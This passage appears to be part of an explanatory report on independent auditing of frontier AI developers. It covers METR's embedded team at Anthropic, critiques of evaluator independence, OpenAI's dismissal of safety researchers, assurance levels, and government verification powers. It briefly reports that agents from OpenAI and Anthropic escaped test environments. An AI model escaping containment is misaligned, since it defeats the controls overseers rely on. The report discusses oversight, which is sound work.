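| Assessment of research speed (November) | Internal measurements, scores of unreleased models and staff | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Embedded team (announced in October) | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team can see | No veto over publication of the risk analysis |

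Anthropic announced the arrangement in the last row in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It covers six METR staff, who also received company hardware and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and rules out those who hold shares in the company they evaluate.

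METR did the Mythos 5.1 work without pay, which removes one reason to please the company. But a company can still cut off an unpaid evaluator's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, examines the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and the alternatives. One alternative is for the company to pay into a common fund, which someone else uses to hire an auditor they choose.

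Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

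METR's published criticism is evidence against part of this, because a merely friendly evaluator would be unlikely to have called its host's evidence inadequate in May and again in October. But the criticism doesn't give METR the power to stop a release, and Gyges's point about revocable access still stands. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

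Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the companies could join the debate, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

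The November assessment shows how hard this is when the most useful evidence is also a trade secret. Redactions don't always weaken an assessment this much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Where the hidden evidence matters, a company could let a second evaluator see it and publish a separate judgement, so that readers don't have to rely on one team.

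Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

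Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the rules and the messages. Employees elsewhere may become more cautious with evaluators whichever side is right. A developer can reduce that effect by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may tell the evaluator, which channels they may use, and who decides in doubtful cases.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean that someone spent two days reading a report or a year inspecting a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest level, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels don't rate the model's safety, so a dangerous model could still receive a very thorough audit.

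A light audit of the email assistant might consist of reading the release record and trying 100 new attacks. In a stronger audit, the auditors would take logs directly from the company's systems and interview staff without a manager present. To guard against deception, they would also need to make sure nobody could run tests on computers the auditors didn't know about. That would be excessive for an email product, but it might be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

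### What governments can verify

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then have the power to verify their claims. This approach is meant to avoid both locking in bad rules too early and waiting until serious harm has occurred.

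The plan depends on having people who can do the verification, and the Carnegie paper says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. It also recommends that the state ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's approach could spread.

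Independent experts will be hard to find. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential risk summaries. The state needs such people, but a small group of specialists who move between companies, regulators and research centres will find it hard to stay independent of one another.

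The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies escaped test environments. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

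Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that the Commission therefore has no authority over tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission could examine the released product but not the testing before its release, when these incidents happened.

### What outside checks have caught

So far, outsiders have mostly caught weak evidence and overconfident wording, such as the miscounted survey answer and the estimate of "less than two". The request for transcripts also led Anthropic to an incident it had overlooked. But none of the METR reviews described here stopped or delayed a release, and most appeared after the models were in use. They also provide little evidence on whether an auditor would notice a deleted test run or a last-minute change to the released version.

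A company could measure how well its auditor detects faults by planting some, as some teams do to test their gates. The email assistant's team could supply a copy of its release record, and someone outside the team should add ten faults, such as a missing run, a backdated rule and an unsigned exception. The team is unlikely to think of the faults it would overlook itself. An auditor who found seven would have a detection rate of 70%, but with only ten faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.
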